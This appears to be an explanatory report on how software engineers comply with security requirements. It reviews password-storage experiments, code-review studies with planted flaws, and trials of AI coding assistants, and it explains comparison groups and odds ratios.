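# How software engineers respond to safety requirements, and what that predicts for AI labs

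## What is asked of engineers, and how researchers measure the response

In this report, a safety requirement is any demand on software engineers meant to protect people other than the software's buyer or builder. An engineer may have to keep attackers out of a customer database, collect no more personal data than a product needs, or make a website usable for blind visitors. Many companies also want a second engineer to read each change before it goes live. At the companies that build the most capable AI models, engineers may now have to test a model for dangerous abilities before release. Engineers often fall short of such demands, and researchers have measured by how much and what affects how well they comply. The AI companies' rules are new and have little track record, so predictions of how engineers will treat them must rely mostly on evidence from older requirements.

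In much of engineering, "safety" has a narrower meaning, the prevention of physical harm. NASA's *Software Assurance and Software Safety Standard* (2022) applies the term "safety-critical" to things that could lead to "severe injury, major damage, or mission failure". On this view, security is a separate subject. Zhao (2026), in *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, a paper about the Chinese word that covers both ideas, cites Bloomfield and Rushby's rule that safety concerns harm a system may do to its surroundings, while security concerns harm the surroundings may do to the system. Zhao points out that the two can overlap, since an attack over a network can disable a train's brakes.

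Most of the cases that follow (passwords, app permissions, web pages) aren't about safety by the narrow definition, but they belong together because in each one the engineer does the extra work, and somebody else, usually a stranger, suffers if the engineer skips it. The same is largely true of safety work at an AI company.

### The path of a code change

Suppose a company wants to let its users upload a profile picture. The work starts with a task description, which programmers often call an issue. Issues ranged from brief notes to detailed analyses in the open-source projects studied in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Somebody can add a requirement to the issue, such as "remove the location data that phones store inside photos", but often nobody does. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF)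 Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, observes that few standard models of software development address security in detail, so organisations usually have to add it themselves.

Next an engineer writes the code. A requirement affects the code only if the engineer remembers it or the tools enforce it. For example, if the company's image library removes location data by default, the product meets the requirement even if the engineer never thinks about it.

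Automatic checks then run on the code. Some test whether the upload works. Others use static analysis, in which a program inspects the source code for likely faults without running it. Such a program might flag that the upload page accepts any file, including a malicious script.

Another engineer then reads the change, a step called code review. In open-source projects, the author submits a "pull request", a proposal to merge the change into the shared code, and usually revises it after the reviewer's comments. At Google, there may be several rounds before the reviewer marks the change "looks good to me". One such mark is enough by default, although every change needs approval on three separate aspects. A reviewer can raise a requirement that everyone else has missed, but only if the reviewer thinks of it. Google's *Critique*, a chapter on the company's review tool, describes automatic "presubmit"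 checks that can stop a change even after approval, when its author tries to commit it (add it to the shared code).

Finally, the company releases the change to users. A security team or a privacy lawyer may have to approve it first, and the app store can reject a change to a phone app.

Booth and colleagues favour introducing requirements early, which engineers call "shifting left", because the same level of security generally takes less effort the sooner a team attends to it. But an engineer is more likely to overlook a line in a task description than a refused release. Weaknesses can also come from outside the code. Booth and colleagues list bad configuration settings, mistaken assumptions about what to trust, and outdated risk analyses. The photo upload could pass every check on the day of its release and become unsafe a year later because somebody changed a setting on the server.

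### Four ways of studying the response

*The Evolution of Empirical Methods in Software Engineering* (2019) describes a framework with three things researchers want: results that hold for many kinds of people, precise control over behaviour, and a realistic setting. Researchers using any of the usual methods give up at least one.

Surveys and interviews reach many kinds of engineers cheaply and are the obvious way to find out why someone did something, but people report intentions and impressions, which can be wrong. Becker and colleagues had 16 experienced programmers carry out 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, with AI tools randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 percent, but the tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. The slowdown result is dated, since the tools were from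 early 2025 and METR (2026), the research organisation behind the trial, has since written that AI probably speeds developers up more now than it did then. Still, the programmers misjudged work they had just finished, on a question where an honest answer would not have embarrassed anyone, and engineers asked about skipped security checks have more to lose by answering honestly.

Some researchers now allow for the gap between what developers believe and what is measured. In a survey about gains from AI, published in May by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast, and METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of the value AI added to their work. METR suspects that its staff had the earlier evidence of this gap in mind. *An Exploratory Study on the Engineering of Security Features* (2025), which is based on interviews with developers, ends by calling on others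 to compare what developers perceive with what their software does.

A programming experiment makes that comparison directly. The researcher gives everyone the same task and then reads the code. Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, paid developers $60 each to build a small web application with user accounts, and scored each working program from 0 to 5 by how many of five common weaknesses it avoided. Researchers can control conditions well in such a study, but the stakes are artificial because no real user's data is at risk. Samples also tend to be small, because programmers are expensive and hard to recruit. Jost and colleagues sent out 2,138 invitations through the freelance site Upwork and ended up with 159 usable participants, which is a large sample for this field. *Sampling in Software Engineering Research* (2020) warns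 that an experiment with twelve participants can't normally detect a modest effect, and Jost and colleagues say that even their experiment may have missed smaller effects.

Field trials take place on a live platform, where engineers have real products and deadlines. The researcher or the platform's owner introduces an intervention to change how engineers handle a requirement, then observes what happens. Google's permission warnings to app developers on its Play store are an example. The main advantage of field trials is realism, but the engineers who receive the intervention may already differ from those who don't, particularly if the platform picked them for a reason.

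The remaining method is to scan finished software and count how often it meets a requirement. A scan can cover a million products, doesn't depend on anyone's memory, and can be done without the engineers knowing. But it doesn't show why engineers acted as they did. If a web page lacks a text description for an image, the engineer may never have heard of the requirement, may have run out of time, or may have decided it wasn't worth the trouble, and each of these calls for a different remedy. Researchers with access to a company can learn more about the reasons by combining methods. *Modern Code Review*, a study of code review at Google, combined the logs of 9 million reviewed changes with 12 interviews and a survey with 44 respondents.

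### Deception studies

Engineers will probably pay more attention to security if they know researchers are watching for it, so some researchers hide what they are studying. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) defines deception as an intentional act of misrepresentation, and breaks it down into who deceives whom, how and for what purpose.

Researchers who study developers can deceive them mildly or drastically. Naiakshina, Danilova and Smith (2022), in *Lessons Learned in Five Years of Conducting Security Studies With Software Developers*, call the mild form "security deception". Participants know they are in a study, but the researchers tell them it is about something else, such as how easy a programming tool is to use. In "study deception", participants don't know there is a study. The researchers set up a front company, hire freelancers for what looks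 like an ordinary job, and reveal the truth afterwards, which is called debriefing.

Researchers compare prompted and unprompted engineers to separate ability from habit. Prompted engineers get a task description that explicitly asks for security, which tests whether they can deliver it. Unprompted engineers get the same task without that request, so their work shows whether they think of security on their own. Naiakshina and colleagues argue that the unprompted version is closer to working life, because clients without a technical background ask for software that works and rarely ask for security. The password experiments in the next section rely on this comparison.

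Some studies hire people under a false job description, and the researchers have to justify that deception to an ethics board. Naiakshina and colleagues tested whether the deception was necessary by repeating their fake-job study with freelancers who knew that it was research. They found no significant difference between the two groups. This is encouraging for researchers who would rather not deceive participants, but it is one result about one task. The samples in this line of work were also smaller than Naiakshina and colleagues would have liked, so the comparison could easily have missed a real difference. They themselves say that the finding certainly doesn't generalise to all security studies with developers.

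Researchers may also deceive participants for reasons that have little to do with realism. Jost and colleagues compared people who used Google's AI tool Gemini with people who used no AI. In a pilot run, one participant quit on learning that they were in the group without AI. In the main study, the researchers therefore told participants only that they were studying how developers program with a certain web framework, and explained the rest at the end. They still instructed all participants to pay attention to the security requirement.

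### Knowing, attempting, meeting, and reducing harm

Asking whether engineers comply with a safety requirement can mean asking at least four things: whether they know about it, whether they attempt to follow it, whether they meet it, and whether the harm falls. A good figure for one of these is weak evidence about the next. Take a rule that every image on a public website must have a text description, which software can read aloud to a blind visitor. An engineer may not know the rule, or may know it and not attempt to follow it. An engineer who does attempt it may fail by filling in the field with "IMG_2041.jpg", which an automatic checker might well accept but which is useless to the visitor. Even if every description is excellent, the visitor is no better off when the payment button doesn't work with the reading software.

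Many failures to comply with the law happen because developers are unaware of their obligations or confused about them, according to *Report on the Designing Accountable Software Systems Workshop* (Albiston, Breaux and colleagues, 2026).

Telling people to mind security doesn't close the gap, though. Every participant in the experiment by Jost and colleagues was told to do so, yet those who worked without AI scored 1.81 out of 5 on average, and those with the paid version of Gemini 2.26. In the group without AI, 96 percent of the working programs were open to cross-site request forgery, an attack in which a malicious page makes a visitor's browser send commands to another site where the visitor is logged in. Participants with a background in security averaged 1.95, against 2.20 for those without one, a difference that could be chance. The scores can't show how many people tried to prevent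 the attack and failed, and how many never tried, because the finished code looks much the same in both cases.

The hardest step to study is whether meeting a requirement reduces harm. One reason is what Albiston and colleagues call "symbolic compliance", where an organisation's practices don't match its public claims or its audit reports. An auditor who reads only the documents would record a success. Even honest compliance may not prevent a particular harm, because attackers choose where to attack. A company can fix nine security flaws and still lose its customers' data through a tenth. Researchers can count the fixed flaws fairly easily but can rarely observe the break-ins that didn't happen, so they mostly measure only whether engineers met the requirement.

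### Why a compliance rate needs a comparison group

In a hypothetical company, 400 teams use an outdated encryption library. The security department sends a reminder to 200 of them. Three months later, 120 of those 200 teams (60 percent) have replaced the library, and the department is pleased with its reminder.

Of the 200 teams that got no reminder, 100 also replaced the library, because its supplier announced that it would stop supporting the old version. This comparison group shows roughly what would have happened without the reminder. The reminder accounts for the difference between 60 and 50 percent, or 10 percentage points. About 20 of the 120 reminded teams that replaced the library therefore did so because of the reminder.

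The mistake can also make an effective training course look like a failure. Suppose the share of teams following a good practice falls from 80 to 75 percent after the course, while the share among comparable teams that didn't take it falls to 60 percent.

The 10-point difference between teams with and without the reminder is only just statistically significant. With 200 teams in each group, the usual 95 percent margin of error for the difference is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4/200 + 0.5 × 0.5/200), or about 9.7 points. With 20 teams in each group, the margin would be about 31 points, and a 10-point difference would be very weak evidence that the reminder had an effect.

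A bigger sample won't help if the groups differ from the start. Perhaps the department first reminded the teams that have a security specialist, and those teams would have replaced the library sooner anyway. The standard solution is to choose at random which teams get the reminder. With enough teams, the specialists then end up spread about evenly across both groups.

Participants don't always follow their random assignment. Jost and colleagues excluded seven participants from the group without AI for using it anyway, and another 23 from the other two groups for not using the version of Gemini they were supposed to use. Such exclusions are hard to avoid, but they make the groups less comparable, since people who ignore instructions may also write different code. METR had a worse form of this problem when it repeated its trial with newer AI tools. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers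 said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI condition. METR concluded that its new data gave an unreliable signal and probably understated how much AI helps. Similarly, if the teams that most dislike a tedious safety checklist withdraw from a trial of it, or keep their awkward projects out, the results will make the checklist look better than it is.

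## Storing passwords when nobody asks for security

Password storage is a good test of whether engineers think of security without being asked, since almost every site with user accounts has to do it and the right methods are well documented. A group at the University of Bonn has tested this since 2017 in versions of one experiment, with students, freelancers and company employees. In each version, the researchers compared prompted participants, whose task description asked for secure storage, with unprompted ones.

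### What counts as secure storage

A site needs a record of each password to check logins. The simplest record is the password itself, in plain text, but then anyone who steals the database can read every password and try it on other sites, because people reuse them. The safer method is to run each password through a hash function, which is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse, and store only the result. At login, the site hashes what the user typed and compares the result with the stored one.

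A thief can still hash a list of common passwords and look for matches, and engineers have two ways of slowing this down. One is a salt, a random string that the site creates for each user, mixes into the password before hashing, and stores beside the result. The thief then has to hash "password123" again for each user, rather than hashing it once to find everybody who chose it.

A slow hash function also protects stored passwords, because it makes each guess take longer. If one guess takes a millionth of a second, a thief can try ten million common passwords in ten seconds. If it takes a tenth of a second, the same list takes more than 11 days per user, and someone logging in barely notices the delay. MD5, an old function that many programmers still use, is very fast. PBKDF2 and bcrypt are slow because they repeat the calculation thousands of times, and Argon2 also needs a lot of memory.

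The Bonn researchers scored each program from 0 to 7, with one point each for hashing, salting, a long enough hash, enough repetitions, a memory-intensive function like Argon2, a random salt and a long enough salt. They treated 6 points as the industry standard. Separately, they counted a program as "secure" if it hashed passwords at all. Most figures people cite from these studies use this lenient yes-or-no measure, under which even unsalted MD5, with 1 point out of 7, counts as secure.

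### Students in the laboratory

Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, gave 20 computer science students up to eight hours to write the registration and login code for a social network. They wanted to know whether developers store passwords badly because they don't think of security or because the job is too hard. Half the students read that the study was about secure password storage, and the other half read that it was about how usable certain Java frameworks were. The researchers made the task long on purpose so that security had to compete with other work.

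None of the unprompted students stored the passwords securely. Some students understood the security practices well but didn't apply them. Half of each group worked with Spring, a framework that includes a ready-made tool for secure storage, but the tool is optional and the unprompted students didn't use it.

A year later, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2018), in *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies*, enlarged the sample to 40. They kept 18 of the original 20 students, so this wasn't an independent replication. Two of the 20 unprompted students attempted a secure solution, but neither handed one in. One of them had hashing working, then accidentally deleted part of the code and couldn't repair it. Of the 20 prompted students, 14 attempted a secure solution, 12 succeeded by the generous bar, and nine reached 6 points.

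Eight of the 20 students who were explicitly asked to store passwords securely still did not. Two tried and failed. The other six never tried, and all of them blamed technical difficulties. One wrote that database errors had kept them from focusing on storing the password securely. Three of the six never got registration working. Even students who knew that the study was about security wanted a working program first and planned to add the protection afterwards.

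All 12 successful students copied their security code from websites. Earlier researchers had mostly warned against copying, because Stack Overflow, the question-and-answer site for programmers, contains a lot of insecure code. In Bonn, the outcome depended on which page a student found. The nine who scored 6 had found up-to-date examples. Another student copied code from a 2013 tutorial that used a repetition count of 1,000, when NIST by then recommended 10,000.

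### Freelancers who believed the job was real

Of the 28 students who didn't deliver a secure solution, 15 said they would have done so for a real employer. Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues tested this in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password* (2019) by posing as a start-up. They first tried the university task on one freelancer, who took it for a student's homework. So they invented a sports photo-sharing company, built a website for it, and told freelancers that its developer had just left. Forty-three completed the job, and the researchers left one out of the statistics because that person suspected it was a study.

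Although the freelancers believed that real people would use the code, 4 of the 21 unprompted ones stored passwords securely in their first submissions (19 percent), compared with 13 of the 21 prompted ones (62 percent). The unprompted freelancers did slightly better than the unprompted students, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

The generous bar makes these results look better than they are. Five of the 13 "secure" submissions from prompted freelancers used MD5 without a salt and earned 1 point. Five of the 21 prompted freelancers and 2 of the 21 unprompted ones met the industry standard of 6 points. By that measure, the advantage of asking drops from 43 percentage points to 14, and a 14-point gap could be chance in groups this small. An explicit request got many more freelancers to attempt security, but it is much less clear that the request got more of them to meet the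 industry standard.

Many of the freelancers who failed thought they were complying. Eight, four of them prompted, used Base64, which rewrites data in a different set of characters and which any programmer can quickly undo. "It is very tough to decrypt," one of them explained. Six others encrypted the passwords, which is also the wrong method because anyone with the key can reverse it. Almost all of these six built the key from the website's name.

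When a freelancer delivered code that stored passwords in plain text, the researchers asked for secure storage. They made this request 18 times, including three times to freelancers whose task description had already asked for it. Twelve of the 18 then added a hash function, and the other six chose Base64 or encryption. The median time to add it was about three hours. One freelancer replied "Sure, it's a piece of cake" and added unsalted MD5 within ten minutes. Another asked for €20 more. The researchers accepted anything that looked hashed, as a client with no technical knowledge probably would.

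The researchers also randomly assigned pay of either €100 or €200. At €200, 11 of 22 first submissions were secure, compared with 6 of 20 at €100. If pay made no difference, a gap that large would still occur by chance about one time in five. The study could detect only large effects, so it doesn't settle whether higher pay leads to more secure submissions.

Pay had a clearer effect on who took the job. When the offer mentioned security, 11 of 31 freelancers accepted €100 and 14 of 20 accepted €200. When it didn't, 12 of 18 accepted €100. Freelancers seem to see security as extra work and expect more pay for it. The difference in acceptance rates also complicates the main comparison, because the researchers assigned people to groups before making the offers. Those who accepted €100 for a secure version may have been unusually confident, or may not have read the description closely.

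### The replication without deception

Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues (2020), in *Replication*, offered the same kind of job on the same platform but announced it as a study. Of the submissions from freelancers who weren't asked for security, 5 of 21 (24 percent) were secure, compared with 15 of 22 (68 percent) from those who were asked, a difference of 44 percentage points. The margin of error, calculated as in the earlier encryption library example, is about 27 points either way, so the true effect could be anywhere from about 17 to 71 points, and even 17 would be a large effect for one extra request.

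| Participants | Secure, unprompted | Secure, prompted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 2018 | 0 of 20 (0%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 60 points |
| Freelancers, deceived, 2019 | 4 of 21 (19%) | 13 of 21 (62%) | 43 points |
| Freelancers, told it was a study, 2020 | 5 of 21 (24%) | 15 of 22 (68%) | 44 points |

The last two rows look almost identical, which suggests that the deception made little difference, but recruitment and frameworks also changed between the studies. In 2019 the researchers picked the freelancers and gave all of them the framework without a security tool. In 2020 freelancers applied for the study themselves, and some worked with Spring. If people take less care when they know that no real data is at stake, Spring's security tool could have hidden that effect.

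### Why participants left security out

After the task, the 20 unprompted students in the 2018 study explained their choices. Eight hadn't known that hashing and salting mattered, and two believed their passwords were safe although they had done nothing to protect them. Lack of knowledge therefore explains about half the cases. Three said that working software was more important to them, two said that security wasn't part of the task, and three had known it was needed but gave no reason for leaving it out. The remaining two had tried to secure the passwords. Naiakshina and colleagues warn that these answers may be wrong, since a student might claim knowledge out of embarrassment or claim ignorance to avoid explaining a choice.

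Freelancers tended to put the responsibility on the client. Ten said security should be in the task description, and one asked where the requirement was written because "I might have missed it". Another asked whether to store the passwords securely, then delivered a plain text version before anybody could answer.

Participants were poor judges of their own habits. Thirty freelancers said they store passwords securely even without instructions, but the first submissions from 14 of them were insecure. Nine of the prompted students said the same, which is hard to believe because only two of the 20 unprompted students tried to store passwords securely.

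Leaving security out of a task description might also discourage people who would otherwise have included it. Both unprompted students who attempted it gave up, while 12 of the 14 prompted students who attempted it followed through. Naiakshina and colleagues raise this possibility, but only two unprompted students tried, and the difference wasn't significant after correcting for multiple tests. If they are right, a manager who lists ten features without mentioning security may lead a knowledgeable engineer not to spend time on it.

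### Is this only about students, or only about studies?

The freelancer studies are a good answer to the complaint that students don't behave like professionals. *Don't Blame Developers!* (Naiakshina, 2020) adds 36 developers employed by companies. They submitted significantly more secure solutions than the students, and chose better settings than students or freelancers. But explicitly asking for security still had a significant effect on them. The students' figures are therefore a fairly good guide to whether asking helps, but not to how many company passwords are stored in plain text.

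The company developers knew they were taking part in research because, as Naiakshina and colleagues explain, it wasn't realistic to hire company employees for a small task without telling them. So none of the Bonn studies observed employees doing what they believed was ordinary work. Some evidence comes from outside the series. In 2007, nine teams of professionals built the same web application in a contest, and later analysts found that the teams hadn't used the secure password storage that many of their frameworks offered. In 2024, the Irish data protection regulator penalised Meta, which has many security engineers, for storing passwords in plain text.

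I find the length of the task a more serious worry.

In an experiment by Acar and colleagues, which Naiakshina and colleagues discuss, 307 GitHub users did a short exercise that involved little besides storing a user's credentials. Nobody asked them for security either, yet only 17 percent stored the passwords in plain text, and a little over half met that study's standard for secure storage. They were also more experienced than the Bonn students, so the shorter task may not fully explain the difference. Still, the result of zero out of 20 is probably specific to jobs where password storage is one item among many, as it is in most real jobs.

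*Code Reviewing as Methodology for Online Security Studies with Developers* (Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues, 2021) reports that an explicit request for security also raised security awareness among freelancers who reviewed password code instead of writing it.

### Writing a specification first

A company can't list every security concern in every task, and engineers may stop listening if it tries. Hallett, Patnaik and colleagues (2021), in *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen*, tested whether developers would remember security on their own if they had to plan their code before writing it. They recruited 138 developers online, paid them £5 each, and asked them to write code or pseudocode for storing a password. They told a randomly chosen group to first write a specification, in any form, describing how the password should be stored. The instructions didn't mention security.

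Developers who had to write a specification averaged 1.03 out of 7 on the Bonn scale, and the others averaged 0.47. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.024), but both scores are very low, and only two of the 138 developers reached the industry standard. In the specification group, 27 of 61 developers (44 percent) hashed the password, compared with 26 of 77 (34 percent) in the other group. This gain of about 10 percentage points is far smaller than the gains of 43 and 44 points from explicitly asking freelancers for security, although the participants and tasks differ too much for an exact comparison.

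The comparison probably slightly understates the benefit of planning, because 43 of the 77 developers in the other group said afterwards that they had made a specification or plan anyway. But those 43 averaged only 0.53, barely more than the 0.38 of those who hadn't planned. Some of the low scores may also come from confusion about the task, as fifteen participants only checked whether the password contained suitable letters, numbers and symbols before storing it. Planning gives developers a chance to recall what they know about password storage, but many of these developers knew little or had outdated knowledge.

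### AI assistants

AI tools can supply that knowledge, but three early experiments summarised by Jost and colleagues had mixed results on whether this makes code safer. In Perry and colleagues' study of 47 students and professionals, those given an assistant built on an early OpenAI coding model wrote less secure code. Sandoval and colleagues had 58 students write a shopping list program in C, and found that AI users produced security bugs at a rate at most 10 percent higher than those without AI. Asare and colleagues studied 25 people using GitHub Copilot and found more secure solutions to the harder of two problems but no effect on the easier one. The samples were small, the tasks differed, and the tools are now several generations old, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

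Jost and colleagues ran a larger experiment. Developers without AI averaged 1.81 out of 5, those with free Gemini averaged 2.07, and those with the paid version averaged 2.26. The differences narrowly missed statistical significance, since chance would produce gaps this large about 8 times in 100 if AI made no difference. This doesn't prove that Gemini had no effect. Developers with more years of programming experience scored significantly higher.

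Password storage showed the largest gap of the five weaknesses. Among working programs, 40 percent of those written without AI stored passwords insecurely, compared with 17 percent of those written with free Gemini and 20 percent with the paid version. Combining the two Gemini groups gives a difference of about 22 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 16. The largest of five gaps will tend to look impressive, so this one needs confirming. But it makes sense that an AI tool would help most with a common problem that has a standard solution.

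The researchers told every participant to pay attention to security, so the experiment can't show what happens when nobody asks. That is when developers did worst in Bonn. One participant reported that Gemini's first answers on registration and login didn't hash passwords and "tried storing them in plain text". The experiment also can't show much about current coding agents, which write, run and revise whole changes themselves. Participants used Gemini as an adviser and adopted a little over half of its suggestions, by their own estimate. A developer using an agent has fewer chances to discard a protection that the AI proposes, but also fewer chances to notice that one is missing. To find out which matters more, researchers would have to give agents the same job with and without the request for security.

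In *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) repeated the Bonn task with AI assistants available. They randomly gave each participant an instruction to use an AI tool, an instruction to store passwords securely, both, or neither. In the main experiment, with 80 freelancers, the security instruction still significantly improved scores, and telling people to use AI as well didn't weaken that effect. Those who used AI with security in mind scored higher than those who used no AI. Many participants used AI without being told to, but they often neglected security unless they were asked for it.

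A smaller laboratory study by Yardim and colleagues, with 21 students in 2023, helps explain why. Four of the five students told about security and told to use AI hashed the passwords, as did two of the five told only to use AI and one of the six told only about security. None of the five given neither instruction did. These counts are weak evidence on their own, particularly because nobody in the last group managed to store any user data. The screen recordings are more informative. One student who wasn't told about security asked ChatGPT about checking passwords. It recommended bcrypt and several other things, and the student adopted all of them except bcrypt.

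Another student did have the security instruction, and ChatGPT supplied secure code using bcrypt. The student couldn't load the required library, told ChatGPT so, and asked for another way to hash a password. ChatGPT responded with code that used a fast hash function and no salt. The student pasted it in, and the program scored 2 out of 7.

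## Asking reviewers to look for security problems

The password experiments tested people who write code. In code review, a second engineer can catch what the first one forgot, but review rules usually let the reviewer decide what to look for. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (Braz and Bacchelli, 2022) surveyed 182 developers who review code, and 81 percent said they could choose which aspects to inspect.

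When Braz and Bacchelli asked an open question about which issues reviewers focus on, only 9 of the 182 developers mentioned security, while 23 mentioned performance. After the researchers brought up software vulnerabilities, 111 said they always consider security when reviewing. Neither number is a good estimate of what these developers do, because people leave things out when answering open questions and tend to say yes when asked directly whether they do something responsible. But a reviewer who doesn't think of security when answering a questionnaire about reviewing may well forget it when busy reviewing code.

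Employers expect developers to review for security more often than they support them in doing it. Of the 182 respondents, 126 said that developers at their company or project are responsible for security during review, but only 70 said that it provides security training, and 43 felt that its leaders acknowledge developers who review for security. Security experts review the changes of only 21 respondents.

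Braz and Bacchelli also interviewed ten developers, and seven of them assumed that another team or another part of the system handled security. A front-end developer thought it was more of a back-end concern. A developer whose code almost never leaves the company said "I think about it for like 3 seconds". The freelancers in the Bonn experiments reasoned much as these developers did, saying that the client should have asked.

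Reviewers do raise security concerns on projects where security is obviously important. Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2023) studied 135,560 review comments from the programming language PHP and the widely used encryption library OpenSSL. The reviewers had raised 35 of 40 types of coding weakness. They can evidently recognise a wide range of problems, although the comments don't show how many they missed.

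### An experiment with two planted flaws

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) measured what reviewers miss by planting two security flaws in a 160-line Java change and having 150 people review it online. The change let users register for a web service. Most of the reviewers were software engineers, and about two thirds reviewed code every day.

One flaw was that the program hashed passwords with MD5, the fast, outdated function that some of the Bonn freelancers chose. The other was that if the program failed to save a new user, it wrote the whole database query to a log file, exposing the user's email address and password data to anybody who had access to the log. Two security engineers who tried the task beforehand found both flaws.

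The researchers told all participants that the study was about improving code review, and randomly assigned them to four groups. The control group got no further guidance. The second group was told that the researchers were interested in security issues, and was given a definition of a software vulnerability. The other two groups got the same instruction and a checklist. One checklist had 22 questions, adapted from a 78-item list by the security foundation OWASP, and the other had only the seven relevant to the code under review.

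| Group | Participants | Found the log leak | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No security instruction | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Security instruction | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Instruction and 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Instruction and 7-item checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

The instruction alone raised detection by 43 percentage points for the log leak and 40 points for MD5. An explicit request raised secure password storage among freelancers by similar amounts, 43 and 44 points. The margin of error for the MD5 result is about 20 points either way, so the true gain could be as small as 20 points, which is still large for an instruction that takes almost no effort.

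The only person in the control group who found the log leak worked at a bank that sends its staff warnings about sensitive information in logs. Another control participant, who missed it, admitted to "optimizing for code structure/readability/architecture instead of security" and doubted they would have found it anyway. About half of the reviewers who were asked to look for security problems missed the leak too.

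The same instruction would probably have less effect at a company than it did in the experiment. Reviewers who learn that researchers are interested in security will suspect there is a flaw to find, whereas most changes at work contain none. The participants also reviewed only one change, and an engineer who sees "remember to check security" on every change for a year may stop noticing it. Braz and colleagues removed other problems from the code, so the experiment couldn't show whether reviewers who concentrate on security miss more of the ordinary bugs.

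### Eight times the odds, three times the probability

Braz and colleagues report that asking reviewers to focus on security multiplies their odds of detecting a vulnerability by eight. Their summary wrongly calls this an increase in probability. In the control group, 21 percent of reviewers found the MD5 vulnerability, and eight times that would be 168 percent.

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. In the control group, 8 of 33 people found at least one of the two flaws and 25 found neither, so the odds were 8/25, or 0.32. In the other three groups combined, 84 of 117 found at least one and 33 found neither, so the odds were 84/33, or about 2.55. These odds are about eight times those in the control group.

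The corresponding probabilities are 24 percent and 72 percent, so reviewers with the instruction were three times as likely to find a flaw. Odds ratios and ratios of probabilities are nearly the same when an event is rare, but they differ widely when it is common, as finding a flaw was among the instructed reviewers.

The ratio also depends heavily on the flaw. For MD5, the instruction alone multiplied the probability of detection by 2.9 and the odds by 5.8. For the log leak, it multiplied the probability by 15 and the odds by 28, but only one person in the control group, the bank employee, spotted that leak. One more detection there would have roughly halved both numbers. The gain in percentage points is a safer measure of the instruction's effect.

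### Whether a checklist adds anything

Neither checklist improved detection significantly over the instruction alone. The largest difference was for MD5, which was found by 68 percent of reviewers with the short checklist and 61 percent of those with only the instruction. (The paper prints 61 percent for both groups, but 28 of 41 is 68 percent.) The margin of error on that difference is about 21 points, so the short checklist might have lowered detection by as much as 13 points or raised it by as much as 28. Braz and colleagues had calculated that their main analysis needed at least 143 participants, and the checklist comparison, which leaves out the control group, had 117. The results are good evidence that a checklist adds less than the instruction did, but the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

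Of the 76 people who had a checklist, 32 found it helpful. Several noticed the log leak only after rechecking the code because of an item on the list. Others had spotted the flaws already, ignored the list, or didn't know enough to use it. One person with a checklist missed the password flaw and explained, "I wasn't aware that MD5 was this vulnerable". A checklist that named unsafe functions would probably have helped this person more than one with a general question.

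*Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?* (Wurzel Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues, 2022) tested checklists on ordinary bugs. The researchers hired 70 developers from an Indian outsourcing company to each review one small and two large changes to a text editor, and analysed the results of 67. Some developers worked without help, some had an 18-item checklist, and others had a guided version that led them through the code piece by piece and showed only the items relevant to each piece.

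The developers found only about 8 percent of the bugs on average. In the small change, those without help found 7 percent, those with the checklist 14 percent, and those with the guided version 20 percent. In one large change the order was reversed, at 9, 7 and 6 percent, and in the other the figures were 1, 4 and 2 percent. All three reviews together took an average of 82 minutes with the guided version and 51 minutes without help. A few of the differences were statistically significant, but with so many comparisons some would be significant by chance. Most participants didn't regularly review code, and 39 of them had already worked more than eight hours that day. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues conclude that they can't establish a strong relationship between guidance and performance.

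Older research is also inconsistent. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024), a survey of the field, concludes that checklists help in complex reviews but may make reviewers worse at simple ones. Braz and colleagues cite one analysis in which outsiders were 2.92 times as likely to find a new vulnerability when developers hadn't followed the OWASP checklist while coding. But the checklist may not explain that difference, because careful teams are probably more likely both to follow checklists and to write safer code.

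Braz and colleagues didn't test a checklist alone, because every participant who got one had also read the instruction to look for security issues. A checklist might still help at a company where nobody gives that instruction, since a short list in the review tool could provide the same reminder. It might also help more with long changes or obscure flaws than with the 160 lines of code in the study, which contained one of the best-known weaknesses in password storage. But a company choosing which to try first has better evidence for the plain instruction, which also takes less of the reviewer's time.

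### Does more review go with fewer flaws?

Companies require review to reduce flaws in the finished product, and studies that use planted flaws can't show whether it does. *Large-Scale Analysis of Modern Code Review Practices and Software Security* (Thompson, 2017) compared many open-source projects on GitHub and found that those that reviewed more of their pull requests tended to have fewer reported security bugs. Review may be the reason, but projects that insist on review may also have better programmers, more tests and stricter rules about passwords.

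*Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) gives more reason for caution. It reanalysed the data behind an influential finding that parts of a program with less review, or less discussion during review, had more defects after release, and added data from Google's Chrome browser. In both datasets, the link between review and defects depended heavily on the other variables in the model, and models without any information on review predicted defects about as well. Past defects and code size were better predictors.

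These weak results don't prove that review is useless. Project records show that somebody approved a change, and perhaps how many people commented, but a careful reading and a quick glance can leave the same record. A team may also assign its most thorough reviewers to its most troublesome code, which would make good review appear linked to more defects.

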